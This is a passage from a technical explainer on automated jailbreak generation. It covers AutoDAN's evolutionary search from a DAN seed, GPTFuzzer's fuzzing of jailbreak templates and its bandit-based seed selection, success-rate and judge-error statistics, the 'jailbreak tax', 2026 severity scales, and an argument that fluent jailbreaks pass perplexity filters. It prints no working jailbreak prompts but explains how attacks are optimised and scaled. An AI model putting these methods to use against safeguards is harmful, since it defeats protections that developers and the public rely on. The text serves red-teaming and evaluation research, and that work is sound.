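### Premature convergence and the starting text

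Selection makes good candidates more common, but it also makes the population more alike. After enough generations, most candidates may descend from one early success. Crossover then exchanges nearly identical parts, and only mutation can introduce anything new. If this happens before the search has found a really good solution, the search has converged prematurely. It may be stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

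The strength of selection affects how soon this happens. In the six-word example, four softmax draws would pick D 1.3 times on average. Multiplying every fitness score by ten keeps the ranking the same but raises D's chance per draw from 32 to 84 per cent, or 3.4 picks in four draws on average. Strong selection exploits a good candidate quickly, but candidates such as A and B may disappear before the algorithm has tried their useful parts in other combinations.

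Liu and colleagues observed such a stall. In the run they show, fitness stopped improving when the algorithm searched only at the sentence level, but kept improving when it also searched at the word level. The word-level search added changes that exchanging sentences could not produce. The perplexity scores suggest that this variety made the prompts somewhat less fluent.

Guo and colleagues also tried differential evolution, another evolutionary method. Their version compares two prompts and mutates only the parts that differ, on the assumption that whatever good prompts have in common is worth keeping. It reached 75.6 per cent accuracy on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 70.6 per cent for their genetic algorithm. They think it may escape local optima more easily when the starting prompts are poor. On most of their other tasks, the two methods' scores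 were much closer.

The starting text also limits what a search can find. When Liu and colleagues replaced the DAN prompt with a plain instruction of similar length and mutated it by simply swapping in synonyms, the success rate on Llama 2 was 27 per cent. Restoring the DAN prompt raised it to 42 per cent, using a language model for the mutations raised it to 56 per cent, and adding word-level search raised it to 61 per cent. The search could therefore succeed without a known jailbreak, but it did much better with one. Fuzzers usually draw on a pool of starting texts instead of one.

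The starting prompts mattered less in a harmless task, when Guo and colleagues evolved prompts for sorting film reviews into five grades of opinion. Their genetic algorithm reached 47.8 per cent accuracy when it started from the ten worst prompts available, 49.3 per cent from ten random prompts and 49.6 per cent from the ten best. A likely reason is that even a bad prompt for this task gets some reviews right, so the algorithm can distinguish better candidates from worse ones immediately.

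The search gets much less information from a model that firmly refuses every candidate. Liu and colleagues report that their algorithm performed poorly on Llama 2 when it had a robust system prompt, and compare this to the vanishing gradients that can stall neural network training. If all candidates have almost the same fitness, softmax gives them almost the same chance of selection, and the search becomes a random walk around the starting text.

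### An agreeable opening is not an answer

A genetic algorithm can increase its fitness score without getting closer to what its designer wanted. In the six-word example, a prompt could score a perfect 1.0 by making the chatbot reply to every question with "I do not know the answer." That reply has exactly six words, and the score depends only on word count.

AutoDAN's fitness function has the same weakness, because it measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. It scores the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, so no single full answer can serve as the target. The probability of a short opening is also quick to calculate and changes gradually, which lets the algorithm distinguish between prompts that all still fail. A model that has begun to agree will often continue, but it may also drift off topic or produce something useless.

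Liu and colleagues noticed that checking replies against a list of refusal phrases counted some off-topic replies as successes, so they had a language model check whether each reply answered the request. On Vicuna, this reduced the success rate of the two-level version from 98 to 92 per cent. On Llama 2, it raised the rate from 61 to 66 per cent, presumably because some replies contained a phrase from the list but answered the request anyway.

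The check also changed the ranking of the methods. The two-level version did slightly better than the sentence-level version on all three models when scored by the list of phrases, but slightly worse on Vicuna and Guanaco when scored by the check. GCG had the best score on Guanaco under the check. The differences on these two models are small, but they provide no evidence that optimising the opening more thoroughly produced more real answers.

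Success rates based on the opening of a reply should therefore be treated with caution. Lapid and colleagues, for example, counted a success when the reply began with the exact target words and contained no refusal phrase. This may partly explain why their rate on Llama 2 was much higher than those of GCG and AutoDAN on the same model, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

A model can agree to a harmful request without giving much help. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had people rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 for how fully the jailbreak had succeeded. A simple search for refusal phrases scored the same replies 0.48 higher on average. The researchers also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a prompt that overcomes a refusal may also make the answer worse, which a fitness score based on the reply's opening cannot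 detect.

Having a judge score the whole reply would make fitness a better measure of real help, but the model would have to generate a full reply for every candidate prompt. Judges also make mistakes, especially on the ambiguous replies that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found hardest to classify. The search would select prompts whose replies the judge wrongly counted as successes as readily as prompts that produced real answers.

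## Fuzzing: mutating seed prompts and testing the results

AutoDAN's search started from one human-written jailbreak. Fuzzing starts from a pool of inputs called seeds, tests altered copies of them, and adds the useful copies to the pool.

### How a software fuzzer finds bugs

The first fuzzers used random input. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they could crash 25 to 33 per cent of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tested. They tried 88 programs on six versions, according to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a textbook chapter about the study.

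A fuzzer needs an oracle, a rule for recognising a failure. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, a later study from the same series by Miller, Cooksey and Moore, counted a failure whenever a program crashed or hung. With this oracle, the tester does not need to know the program's correct output.

Random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. But if the program checks one byte at a time and the fuzzer can detect each success, the fuzzer can keep a partly correct file and work on the next byte. That takes about 256 tries per byte on average, or roughly 1,000 in all.

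American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, uses this kind of feedback. It adds code to the program under test to record code coverage, meaning which parts of the program an input reaches. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, describe how it works in detail. In outline, AFL repeats four steps:

1. Pick an input from the pool.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping bits or inserting a block of bytes.
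3. Run the program on the result.
4. Save the input if the program crashes, and add it to the pool if it causes new behaviour without a crash.

Coverage feedback helps fuzzers reach much more code. *Technical Details*, a description of AFL hosted by its successor AFL++, reports a test on GNU patch, which applies edits to text files. The starting file made the program take 163 different jumps between blocks of code. Blind fuzzing raised this to 265, and AFL, which uses coverage feedback, raised it to 2,597.

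### From programs to language models

A team from Northwestern University and Ant Group adapted AFL to jailbreaks. They described the system first in a preprint, *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), and then in a USENIX Security paper, *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The system's seeds are jailbreak templates, which set up a scenario and leave a blank that is filled with a harmful question to make a complete prompt.

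| Part | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An input file | A human-written jailbreak template |
| Mutation | Changes to bits and bytes | Rewriting by a language model |
| Execution | Running the program | Sending the prompt to the target model |
| Oracle | A crash or a hang | A judge that reads the reply |
| What joins the pool | Inputs that cause new behaviour | Templates that produce a jailbreak |

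AFL's mutations would turn most sentences into nonsense, so GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite templates. Coverage is harder to replace because a language model performs much the same sequence of calculations on every prompt. It therefore has no obvious equivalent of unexplored code, and users of a hosted model could not observe one anyway. Without such a signal, GPTFuzzer discards every template that fails, including those that nearly worked. In the four-byte example, a fuzzer that did this would have to guess all four bytes at once.

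Testing each template on many questions restores some of the missing feedback, because a template that works on 30 questions out of 100 scores higher than one that works on three. But all templates that fail on every question still score zero. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these failures by using signals from inside the model in place of coverage, so it requires white-box access.

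AFL also uses coverage to estimate whether two crashes have different causes, but GPTFuzzer has no comparable way to check whether two successful templates exploit the same weakness.

A jailbreak is usually harder to identify than a software crash, because a model may take on the role a template assigns but withhold the harmful content, or provide it with a warning. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained prohibited content, with or without a warning. They collected 7,700 replies from ChatGPT, and four researchers spent about three days labelling them. The team then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to apply the labels.

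In the preprint, Yu and colleagues compare this judge with others on 1,540 replies kept out of its training data. It matched the human labels 96 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-4 and 71 per cent for a list of refusal phrases. It checked all the replies in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took nearly an hour and a half. The replies answered new questions, but they came from the same 77 templates and the same model as the training data, so the judge might be less accurate on mutated templates or another model's replies.

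### GPTFuzzer's mutations and results

In each round, GPTFuzzer selects a template, mutates it, inserts a question and sends the prompt to the target model. If the judge records a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. The search stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of queries. There are five kinds of mutation:

- writing a new template in the same style
- combining two templates
- lengthening a template
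- shortening a template
- rephrasing a template

The language model that makes these changes picks its words partly at random, so it can produce many variants of one template. Most should remain readable, for the same reason that AutoDAN's prompts did.

For the published experiments, Yu and colleagues used 77 human-written templates and 100 harmful questions. They chose questions on which every one of the templates failed, both with GPT-3.5 Turbo and with the smallest version of Llama 2. They first ran a separate search for each question, with a limit of 500 queries. They then looked for templates that worked on many questions, testing each new template on all 100. With a budget of 50,000 queries, this allowed about 500 new templates per run. The results are averages of five runs:

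| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions jailbroken by separate searches | 97 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Average queries per question in those searches | 225 | 345 |
| Questions on which the best template worked | 89% | 58% |
| Questions on which at least one of the best five worked | 93% | 85% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate these figures, because a separate search stops at the first reply that the judge accepts. In the preprint's test, the judge wrongly accepted 2.7 per cent of the replies that were not jailbreaks. At that rate, a search against a model that never complied would end in an apparent success after 37 queries on average. The actual searches took much longer, so the judge must have made this mistake less often, probably because plain refusals are easier to recognise than the mixed replies that the human-written templates produced. But some of the successes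 may still be errors, and a template added to the pool by mistake can become the parent of others.

The templates also transferred to other models. Yu and colleagues ran another search on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Vicuna together, then tested the five best templates on 100 new questions and 12 other models. For seven of these models, including Claude 1 and the largest Llama 2, more than 80 per cent of the questions worked with at least one of the five templates. The templates did worst on Gemini, which the researchers attribute to the red-teaming it had probably undergone.

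All these models date from 2023 or early 2024. The same templates would probably do much worse on the strongest current models, since FAR.AI's recombinations of known jailbreaks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

In the preprint, Yu and colleagues also tested a method that had ChatGPT reword the best human-written template without any feedback from the target. It did about as well as the human-written templates. On the Llama 2 models, it succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of questions, even with five attempts at each, while GPTFuzzer's best five templates succeeded on around 80 per cent with the largest Llama 2. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because GPTFuzzer also had more kinds of mutation and could make up to 80,000 queries during its search.

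No single mutation was essential. In the published version, leaving out any one of the five mutations lowered the best template's success rate on Llama 2 from 58 per cent to between 51 and 56 per cent. In the preprint, using only one mutation lowered the rate more, from 60 per cent to 47 per cent with combining alone and to 23 per cent with shortening alone.

The quality of the seeds mainly affected the speed of the search. In the preprint, GPTFuzzer ran separate searches on 46 questions for which every human-written template had failed on Llama 2. Starting from the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 queries. Starting only from templates that had failed on every question, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359 queries. When it instead had 50,000 queries to find templates that worked on many questions, the best result was 57 per cent from the good seeds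 and 53 per cent from the failed ones.

Even the failed seeds were jailbreak attempts, though, with ideas the search could build on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their new templates often share expressions and structures with the originals, and that new attack patterns remain hard to find.

### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer must divide a limited number of queries among its seeds. If it always picks the seed with the best record, it may neglect a better one that did poorly by chance in its first few trials. If it tries all seeds equally, it wastes queries on poor ones. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

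Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. After trying each option once, the rule always picks the one with the highest score:

score(j) = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the average reward from option j so far, nⱼ is the number of times it has been tried, and n is the total number of trials. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the option is tried more often.

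Suppose a fuzzer is looking for prompts that make a chatbot answer in exactly six words. It has three seeds, and a trial consists of mutating a seed and testing the result on one question. After 60 trials, the invented results are:

| Seed | Trials | Successes | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with a six-word headline." | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| "Answer with a six-word telegram." | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
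| "Answer with a six-word story." | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.68 |

The fuzzer picks the story seed, even though it has the lowest average, because four trials give little information about it. If its next four trials all failed, its score would fall to 1.14 and the fuzzer would switch to the telegram seed. The fuzzer would still not pick the headline seed, which has the best average, because after 40 trials there is less doubt about how good it is.

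The preprint's version of the formula multiplies the bonus by a constant that controls how much the fuzzer explores. With a constant of 0.25, the headline seed would have the highest score in the example. The preprint also adds one to each seed's trial count, so a newly added seed has a finite score.

Auer and colleagues judged strategies by their regret, the reward a gambler loses on average by not always playing the best machine. They proved that UCB1's regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays, apart from a constant. Going from a thousand plays to a million only doubles the logarithm. If a gambler instead always uses a fixed share of plays on random machines, regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

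This guarantee does not carry over directly to fuzzing, because the proof assumes a fixed set of machines with constant average payouts, while a fuzzer keeps adding seeds. A red team also wants varied successes, but the formula rewards only frequent ones. Yu and colleagues found that UCB concentrated on the descendants of a few seeds, much as a genetic algorithm can converge too early.

Their solution was to modify Monte Carlo tree search, a method that arranges seeds in a family tree with each new template below its parent. The search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the best UCB-type score. The standard method always continues to the end of a branch, so it stops mutating a template once that template has successful offspring. The modified version sometimes stops earlier, and it reduces the reward for successes far down the tree. The published version compares the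 selection rules on Llama 2:

| Selection rule | Best template | At least one of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Each seed in turn | 29% | 57% |
| Random | 34% | 56% |
| Standard tree search | 50% | 78% |
| UCB | 54% | 82% |
| Modified tree search | 58% | 85% |

Selection rules that favoured seeds with a good record did far better than rules that ignored the record. The advantage of the modified tree search over UCB is less certain, because the tree search's results had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 percentage points between runs, about as large as its lead.

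### How fuzzing differs from a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm usually replaces most of its population with offspring of the fittest candidates. AFL instead selects inputs that do something new and adds them to its pool without automatically removing the old ones. This lets it explore file-format features that could not all occur in one file. AFL++'s *Historical Notes* mention an earlier fuzzer that tried to reach as much code as possible with a single file, but similar approaches did little better than blind fuzzing in AFL++'s tests.

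Fioraldi and colleagues compared versions of AFL more thoroughly on 25 programs with known bugs, running each version for 23 hours and repeating each run 20 times. The standard version, which keeps inputs that cause new behaviour, had an average bug-finding score of 83.3. A version that kept only inputs with higher fitness, based on how much code they ran, scored 70.2. A version that used both rules scored 83.1.

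Looking for novelty was therefore better on average, but not always. The fitness-only version did best on four programs and was the only one to find bugs in the PHP interpreter. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the PHP bugs may have been in code the starting inputs already reached, so exploring further would have diverted effort from finding them.

GPTFuzzer combines features of fuzzing and genetic algorithms. It keeps its old templates, as AFL does, but adds any template that succeeds, whether or not it is new. Like a genetic algorithm, it favours successful seeds when selecting what to mutate, and one of its mutations is a form of crossover.

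The terms "fuzzing" and "genetic algorithm" also overlap. AFL's documentation calls the fuzzer an "instrumentation-guided genetic algorithm", and AFL can splice two inputs together. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes its method as fuzzing, although it uses selection, crossover and mutation. Other recent work is closer to software fuzzing. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), for example, mutates the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

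### Why reusable templates multiply the output

A successful template can be combined with any number of requests. Twenty templates and 500 requests give 10,000 prompts, and one more template adds another 500 without further searching. Not all of them will work, and even the best template for Llama 2 failed on 42 per cent of the questions used in the search that found it.

Reusing templates can also save queries when there are many questions. At the average of 345 queries per question, separate searches for 100 questions on Llama 2 would take about 34,500 queries, and every further question would need a new search. The search for general templates took 50,000 queries, but trying its best five templates on another question takes at most five more. The template search would therefore take fewer queries in total after about 150 questions, if the templates worked as well on new questions as on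 the original ones.

The 10,000 prompts would be much less varied than their number suggests, because the 500 prompts from each template would differ only in the request. A defender who learned to recognise a template could block all 500 prompts made from it. GPTFuzzer also leaves the wording of the request unchanged, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could reject such prompts by matching keywords.

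## Success, distinctness and cost: what mass production yields

A claim to have generated 10,000 jailbreaks could mean only that a program wrote 10,000 prompts, or it could mean that a judge rated the replies to all of them as successful jailbreaks. Even if every prompt produced harmful help, the total doesn't show how many different weaknesses the prompts exploit or how useful the help would be to an attacker.

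### Success per attempt and per goal

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. If a program makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 2 per cent. The rate per goal could range from 2 per cent, if two goals account for all the successes, to 100 per cent, if every goal has one success.

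Automation makes repeated attempts cheap, so small rates per attempt matter. If each attempt at a goal independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
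| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each jailbreak attempt against a model has a 1 per cent chance of success, a developer who tries 100 goals once each will see about one success. An attacker who can make 300 attempts at one of those goals has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. Reaching that chance takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the success rate per attempt, so cutting p to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

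The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard and that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use it but warn that real attacks may not fit it. If attacks always succeed on 1 per cent of goals and never on the rest, the average success rate per attempt is still 1 per cent, but 300 attempts at each goal will succeed on only 1 per cent of goals. A search that learns from the replies can do better than the formula predicts, because its later attempts are more likely to work than its earlier ones.

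Sending a harmful request many times can produce apparent successes without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 plainly worded harmful requests 100 times each. Its replies varied because the model picks its words partly at random. With one reply per request, none of the study's three judges recorded a success. With 100 replies, a judge built on the language model Qwen3 recorded a success on half of the requests, and a search for refusal phrases recorded one on all of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the true share is uncertain. Still, a fair test of an attack that makes 100 attempts should compare it with the plain request sent 100 times.

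The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 replies per goal and the story attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They had also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The ranking of models can change too. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, whose ranking under single prompts differed from their ranking under longer conversations.

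A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. The safety company Gray Swan, for example, reports how often hidden instructions compromise a model "within 15 attacks", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### How judge errors add up

Suppose a judge reads the replies from the 5,000 attempts. It accepts all 100 real successes but wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the 4,900 failures. It will record 345 successes, of which 245, or 71 per cent, are false. The share is this high because real successes are rare among the attempts, the same base-rate problem that affects perplexity filters.

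The judge's errors distort the success rate per goal even more. If the errors are independent, a goal with no real success in 50 attempts still has a 92 per cent chance of at least one false success, so the researchers would report that they had jailbroken the model on nearly every goal.

An error rate of 5 per cent is realistic for current judges on difficult replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The most accurate, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly accepted 5.8 per cent of the failed jailbreaks in one set and 3.9 per cent in the other, which contained no plain refusals. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5 per cent of replies correctly, but only 64.7 per cent of the replies it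 accepted were real jailbreaks.

Real jailbreaks made up 22 per cent of that set. If the judges made errors at the same rates in a search where only 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, about one in three of the successes recorded by JADES would be real, and about one in nine of those recorded by JailbreakBench. Both shares would probably be higher in practice, because most failures in such a search are plain refusals, which are easier to recognise. The comparison may favour JADES, because its developers made one of the two sets, but JADES also came first on the other.

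Judges can disagree so much that they reverse a study's conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues ran AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm that evolves readable prompts, and an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They scored the replies in three ways: by the absence of refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with Qwen3 following the scoring rules that Souly and colleagues wrote. The figures are success rates per goal:

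| Attack and model | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN on Vicuna | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| AutoDAN on Qwen3-8B | 86% | 16% | 46% |
| Translation, average of the three models | 96% | 63% | 3% |

The translation attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the final replies that their scorer had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, but it is of no use to the attacker. But the Qwen3 judge was more lenient than the classifier on the science-fiction attack, accepting 37 per cent of the replies while the classifier accepted none. The study had no human labels for individual replies, so it can't show which judge was right in each case.

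People can check the recorded successes, but at five minutes each, 345 replies would take about 29 hours, which is time that automation was supposed to save. A second judge with the same error rate would reduce the 245 false successes to about 12 if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but judges built on similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

### Variants, methods and universal jailbreaks

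Even with a perfect judge, 1,000 successful prompts could all be variants of one method. A count of templates is more informative than a count of prompts, but it can still mislead if one template accounts for most of the successes. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, and one of their measures allows for it:

effective number = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

Here qᵢ is the share of successes that come from template i. If ten templates produce 100 successes each, the effective number is 10. If one produces 910 and the other nine produce 10 each, it is 1.2.

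Different templates may still exploit the same weakness, and comparing their wording cannot rule this out. A more direct test is to train the model or its filter against one template and see which others stop working. Templates that fail together probably depended on the same weakness. Developers can also use this test to learn how many separate repairs they need to make.

The breadth of each jailbreak also matters. A success rate of 90 per cent on 100 requests could come from 90 prompts, each made for one request, or from one universal jailbreak that works on all 90. By FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, GPTFuzzer's best template for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have counted as universal, but its best for Llama 2 would not.

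The hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore more impressive than the same number of single-use prompts, but each is a combination of techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the toolkit drew on more than 60 techniques. Sixty techniques allow 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three, so hundreds of distinct combinations could exploit the same few weak points, and one repair might disable many of them.

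### What a success costs

The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs one cent and 1 per cent of attempts work, a success costs a dollar. Automation lowers the cost of each attempt, and feedback from earlier replies raises the success rate.

FAR.AI estimated the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for these models the methodology report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a statistical lower bound on the cost, which was above $14,200 at the launch. Such a bound comes from using the formula for repeated attempts in reverse. If 1,000 independent random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent, because at any higher rate there would be at least a 95 per cent chance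 of one or more successes.

In this test, the search was far more productive when experts guided the choice of techniques to combine. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 2 per cent for Gemini, compared with 77 and 46 per cent of the 500 expert-guided ones. The expert-guided attacks were also far more likely to work in three or more risk domains.

If a search at one price fails to jailbreak a model, a better search may still succeed. FAR.AI's search found nothing on two models, but Gleave mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can also switch to whichever model is cheapest to jailbreak, although a weaker model may give less useful help.

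### Whether the answers are useful

As Souly and colleagues found, a jailbreak can damage the answer it obtains. Judging the quality of genuinely harmful answers takes expert knowledge, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, either by instruction or by further training, and then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. They called the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

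jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it.

The largest such tax came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR's tax was 91 per cent, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8 per cent of the problems it answered. Other methods, including one that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, caused almost no loss of accuracy.

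Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. To trigger Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals, they rewrote mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs. PAIR and a related attack obtained answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

Newer results are less reassuring for defenders. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with harmless biology questions. The average jailbreak tax, or loss of performance, was 33.1 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but 7.7 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such drop in the tax between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

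The choice of jailbreaks may explain some of this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hid the question in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Unlike PAIR, none of the 28 needed a language model to rewrite the prompt. The team also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

Their results for jailbreaks without ciphers are more relevant to fluent prompts. For jailbreaks that used role-play or inserted instructions, the tax fell to single digits on every model stronger than Haiku 4.5. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, but perplexity had no clear separate effect once the researchers controlled for length. A more fluent prompt would therefore not necessarily produce a better answer.

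The performance loss was larger on tasks that required more reasoning, at 21.8 per cent on the most demanding set of questions compared with 12.0 per cent on the least demanding. In a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a task, not just answer questions, the average loss was 40 per cent. These results come from one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past its current classifiers. The results still give developers good reason not to assume that a jailbroken model will be too impaired to help.

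### The severity scales of 2026

Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 after what Gleave calls an alleged narrow jailbreak, one that would unlock help in a limited area. When the United States government lifted its export controls, Anthropic said the episode had shown that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). The company was already working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for assessing them.

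Anthropic published an early draft in July, when the model was available again, so that developers and governments could discuss the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. The draft covers only cybersecurity and has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if there is no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the assessors stop and assign CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

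Because the rating compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, when the draft supposes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

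The Frontier Model Forum released its similar draft in November. It invited feedback until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advised against relying on the draft in the meantime. This scale has four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two describe severity and the other two describe likelihood:

| Forum's score | Anthropic's name for it | What 0 means | What 3 means |
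|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | Needs continual steering by a skilled person | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
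| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A score of 0 means that ordinary security procedures should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

Automated prompt generation mainly affects the two likelihood scores. It makes discovery easier when it replaces expert work with a cheap search, but a search that needs heavy spending would still score 0 on the Forum's scale. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok cost $58, which almost anyone could afford. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic's draft distinguishes techniques that are already public, those that standard red-teaming can find, and those that require specialist work. As automated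 tools become standard for red teams, fewer techniques will require specialist work.

Automation also makes deployment easier when it produces a reusable template, since a novice can fill in the blank without knowing why it works. Anthropic scores ease of deployment separately from discovery by assuming that the attacker already has the technique, so a template could be rated hard to find but very easy to use.

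Producing more prompts does not by itself increase capability gain. Ten thousand prompts that only unlock help available elsewhere would each score 0. A search could raise this score if its fitness function measured answer quality, because it might then find prompts with a lower jailbreak tax. It could also increase scope by testing every template on several kinds of attack and keeping those that work on the most.

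Neither draft includes a score for the number of prompts. The number could still matter under Anthropic's rule for jailbreaks that can't be fixed quickly, if the prompts exploited many separate weaknesses. Thousands of variants that one filter update could block would not meet that condition.

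## Why fluent jailbreaks pass a perplexity filter

A large supply of jailbreak prompts is of little use to an attacker if a filter stops them before they reach the model. The argument that a perplexity filter cannot do this when the prompts are fluent is short:

1. The filter scores how predictable a text is, not what it asks for.
2. An attacker can put a harmful request in text that is as predictable as ordinary prompts.
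3. When the scores of harmful and ordinary prompts overlap, no threshold separates them without blocking ordinary users.

It follows that a perplexity filter alone cannot stop fluent jailbreaks.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is harmful. A perplexity filter could still work if every effective jailbreak had to be strange text. Its success therefore depends on whether a jailbreak can be both effective and predictable, and on how much the scores of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts overlap.

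### A worked example

Perplexities range from single digits to hundreds of thousands, so it is easier to compare their logarithms. The log-perplexity of a text is simply its average loss per token. Suppose that the log-perplexities of three kinds of prompt follow bell curves (normal distributions) with these invented values:

| Prompts | Mean log-perplexity | Standard deviation | Perplexity at the mean |
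|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 1.0 | about 120 |
| Suffix attacks | 7.5 | 0.6 | about 1,800 |
| Fluent attacks | 4.5 | 0.5 | about 90 |

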